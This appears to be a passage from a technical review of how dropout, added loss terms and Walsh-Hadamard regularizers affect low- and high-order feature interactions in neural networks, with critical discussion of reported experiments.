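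Dropout can make an interaction form more slowly, end up weaker, or both. Suppose the label is a product of k inputs, each 1 or −1, the model outputs w times the same product, and dropout sets each input to zero with probability p. When any input is dropped, the output is zero and w receives no gradient, so w learns at (1 − p)^k of the usual speed but still reaches 1. The final effect is weaker only because dropout normally multiplies the inputs by 1 − p after training, to compensate for no longer dropping any. This multiplies the product by (1 − p)^k, no matter how long the model was trained.

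Lengerich and colleagues measured interactions in real networks by training boosted decision trees to imitate each network's outputs. They started with trees that use one variable each, then fitted trees of depth 2 to what the first trees left unexplained, and so on. This procedure estimates the functional ANOVA, so it describes the network's behaviour over the data rather than on masked versions of one input.

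In one experiment, the inputs were 25 random numbers and the target was pure noise, so every effect the networks learned was spurious. Dropout made these effects smaller and shifted the remaining strength towards low-order effects. In networks with 32 neurons per layer, this happened whether dropout removed inputs or hidden neurons. With 128 neurons per layer, removing hidden neurons had little effect on the complex interactions, but removing inputs still worked well. The difference makes sense because a single hidden neuron can already combine several inputs, and a wider layer has more neurons to spare.

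When the target contained a real effect, networks with little dropout overfitted heavily through high-order interactions. Simple effects tended to form first with or without dropout, but dropout delayed complex effects further. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, favoured simple interactions only slightly, and strong weight decay made networks learn only a constant output.

Suppressing complex interactions does not always improve predictions. The best dropout rate was zero for predicting demand for New York's shared bicycles, which depends on real interactions of orders 2 and 3. Lengerich and colleagues also added k random numbers to each document in a newsgroup collection, and assigned the document to a new category whenever all k numbers exceeded 0.5. They report that the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. The evidence for the last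 decrease is weak, because with k = 3 the accuracy was 41% at both 0.125 and 0.25. The new category also becomes rarer as k grows, from half of the documents to an eighth, so interaction order is not the only thing that changes.

### Interactions in small and large contexts

Quanshi Zhang's group has tried to control interactions more directly by adding terms to the loss. The group introduced the method in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) later repeated and extended the experiments in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*.

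Both papers use "order" in a different sense from the tracking studies. They take a pair of variables, i and j, and measure its joint effect while a set S of other variables, the context, stays visible:

Δ(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The multi-order interaction I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) is the average of Δ over all contexts of m variables, where m is called the order. In "not very good", the interaction between "not" and "good" is −3 at order 0 and −3.1 at order 1. The strength at each order is the average absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾ over pairs and inputs, divided by the mean of those averages across all orders.

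Interaction strength was high when the context held less than a tenth or more than nine-tenths of the variables, and low when it held about half. The group calls this dip the representation bottleneck. It was first observed in image classifiers and networks for tabular data, and Deng and colleagues later found it in language models, vision transformers and networks for three-dimensional scans. The dip was present by about epoch 10 and lasted for the rest of training.

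This finding need not conflict with the reports that untrained networks have mostly middle-order AND and OR interactions and that simple ones soon take over, because an interaction measured in a large context is not necessarily complex. I⁽ᵐ⁾ adds up the AND effects of all sets that contain the pair, weighting each by the chance that a random context includes the set's other members. The pair's own AND effect counts in full for every m. If a network had pairwise AND effects and nothing more complex, I⁽ᵐ⁾ would therefore be equally strong in every context, including the largest.

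The dip could also come largely from averaging. With ten variables, a pair has only one context of size 0 and one of size 8, but 70 of size 4. If the outputs were independent noise, positive and negative values of Δ would cancel most in the middle:

| Context size m | Number of contexts | Strength from random outputs | Strength predicted by the group's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
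| 2 | 28 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 28 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |

Both strengths are relative to m = 0. The same random outputs produce a middle-order peak in total AND strength because that total adds absolute values instead of averaging signed ones. One network can therefore show a peak in one measure and a dip in the other. The multi-order measure also has no salience threshold, so small irregularities that the tracking studies exclude can contribute to it.

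The group's own explanation concerns learning. It splits each parameter update into parts that belong to different context sizes, and assumes that the gradients for different contexts are independent and average to zero. The typical size of the part for m is then proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m)

where n is the number of variables and C(n − 2, m) is the number of contexts. Gradients for middle-sized contexts mostly cancel, so the network should learn those interactions least. For ten variables, however, the formula predicts only a slight recovery at the largest contexts, as the table shows. To match the measured curves, the group replaced n with a smaller number, on the grounds that networks represent their inputs redundantly. Since random outputs produce a dip without any learning, the match is weak evidence for the explanation.

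### Training networks with more or fewer complex interactions

The added loss terms compare the outputs for two nested sets of visible variables, S₁ inside S₂, which contain fractions r₁ and r₂ of all the variables:

Δu = average of v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁)

One loss term rewards the network for classifying correctly from Δu alone. The other penalizes confident classifications from Δu, which discourages the network from using the interactions in Δu.

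If the fully masked output is zero, single-variable effects cancel out of Δu. With r₁ = 0.7, r₂ = 1 and many variables, an AND effect of order k contributes 1 − 0.7^(k−1) of its size to Δu, which is 30% for a pair and 76% for a set of five. A penalty on Δu with these settings should therefore fall mainly on complex AND interactions. The group used this penalty to train "low-order" networks. For "high-order" networks, it penalized Δu with r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 0.5, to discourage classification from small contexts. The printed formula would divide by zero at r₁ = 0, so the group must have used a variant.

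In both cases the measured strengths shifted as intended. The test losses in the table are the sums of the training loss and loss gap that Deng and colleagues report. The accuracies are from the earlier paper.

| Network and data | Test loss: low-order, normal, high-order | Accuracy: low-order, normal, high-order |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.48, 0.58, 0.77 | 87.0%, 88.5%, 88.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.46, 0.51, 0.62 | 90.0%, 90.5%, 90.8% |
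| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 1.85, 2.78, 2.91 | 58.7%, 56.0%, 56.1% |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 1.98, 2.99, 3.36 | 55.6%, 56.2%, 55.4% |

Low-order networks always had the lowest test loss, and high-order networks always had the highest. This is better evidence that complex interactions can do harm than the deletion experiment, in which removing unshared interactions barely changed the test loss. Accuracy did not follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the high-order networks were slightly more accurate than the others despite their higher loss, so their wrong predictions were probably more confident.

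The loss term itself might explain the difference, because it penalizes confident predictions. Low-order networks also fitted their training examples less closely. On CIFAR-10, the low-order AlexNet had a training loss of 0.093, compared with 0.004 for the other two versions. A fair comparison would include a normal network stopped at a training loss of 0.093, and another trained with a similar penalty on confident predictions from complete images. If the low-order network still had the lowest test loss, its interactions would be the more likely cause.

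Complex interactions reduced accuracy more clearly on adversarially altered inputs. On census data, the low-order version of a five-layer network classified 42% of these inputs correctly, compared with 38% for the normally trained version and 7% for the high-order version. On data about television commercials, accuracy varied less, from 30% to 22%.

High-order image classifiers did better when masking removed only the edges of a picture than when it removed random patches, and this difference was larger than in normal networks. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that high-order classifiers use more of an object's overall structure. One would also expect a network trained not to rely on small contexts to do badly when random patches are missing.

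### Penalizing Walsh coefficients

Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023), in *A scalable Walsh-Hadamard regularizer to overcome the low-degree spectral bias*, tried to help networks learn complex interactions instead of suppressing them. They tracked the Walsh coefficients of networks with binary inputs during training. Because of their bias towards low degrees, ordinary networks missed high-degree coefficients and acquired low-degree ones absent from the true function.

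The remedy is a penalty on the size of the coefficients. In its most complete form, the training loss becomes

prediction loss + λ · Σ |W(S)|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the sum runs over all sets S. It may seem odd that a penalty on all coefficients would help the high-degree ones. Suppose the true function is the parity of three variables, and a network has learned the correct output for seven of the eight possible inputs. If it also gets the eighth right, it has one coefficient of 1 and the penalty is λ. If it outputs the opposite sign there, the parity's coefficient falls to 0.75, the other seven coefficients become 0.25 in size, and the penalty rises to 2.5λ. The training examples cannot distinguish between these two functions, but the penalty favours the correct one, although its only coefficient has the highest possible degree.

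The full penalty is impractical for long inputs. The scalable version, HashWH, divides the coefficients into groups and penalizes the absolute value of each group's sum, which can be calculated from far fewer network outputs. Gorji and colleagues report that HashWH helped networks learn the high-degree coefficients and avoid the mistaken low-degree ones. It also improved generalization on four datasets. These gains make sense when the true function has a few important high-degree coefficients and there are too few training examples to reveal them. Learning high-degree coefficients would not help if they reflected only noise.

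*Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) instead supplies the parities as fixed building blocks and trains the model to select and combine them, so gradient descent does not have to construct each parity from the inputs. The method may be useful for logical tasks, but it reveals little about how an ordinary network would acquire the same interactions.

### What a sparsity penalty makes sparse

*Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces* also argues that training should explicitly encourage sparsity. It cites evidence that networks naturally favour dense spectra of low-frequency terms. A network with such a spectrum can still have few salient AND and OR interactions, because whether a function is sparse depends on the terms used to describe it.

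The choice between AND effects and Walsh coefficients matters even more when the loss penalizes them. For a parity of three variables, the absolute values of the Walsh coefficients add up to 1, but those of the AND effects add up to 27. For an AND of three variables, both sums are 1. A penalty on AND effects would therefore discourage a network from learning parity, while a penalty on Walsh coefficients would be the same for both functions.

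Some penalties labelled as interaction penalties act on how much information passes between inputs rather than on the inputs' joint effects. In *Beyond Attention*, Alisetti, Kalagi and Krishnagopal (2025) forecast traffic speeds with a model that learns an "interaction matrix", whose entries control how much information one road passes to another. They add the sum of the entries' absolute values to the loss. Between 50% and 70% of the entries fell close to zero early in training. The model's average error for Shenzhen taxi speeds an hour ahead was 2.97, compared with 4.67 for a standard model.

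The entries are weights for mixing information, so a large entry does not imply that the effect of one road's speed depends on another's. It is also unclear what the penalty does. The model rescales each row of the matrix so that its entries are positive and add up to 1. If the penalty applies after this step, it always equals the number of roads, so it has no influence on training. If it applies before, pushing an entry to zero does not remove the connection, because the rescaling turns zero into a positive weight.

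For forecasts 15 minutes ahead, Alisetti and colleagues report an error of 4.61 for the standard model, 3.06 when weights are learned only for roads that are already connected, and 2.86 for the full matrix. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the weights. They compare several kinds of matrix but report none without the penalty, so there is no evidence that sparsity contributed.
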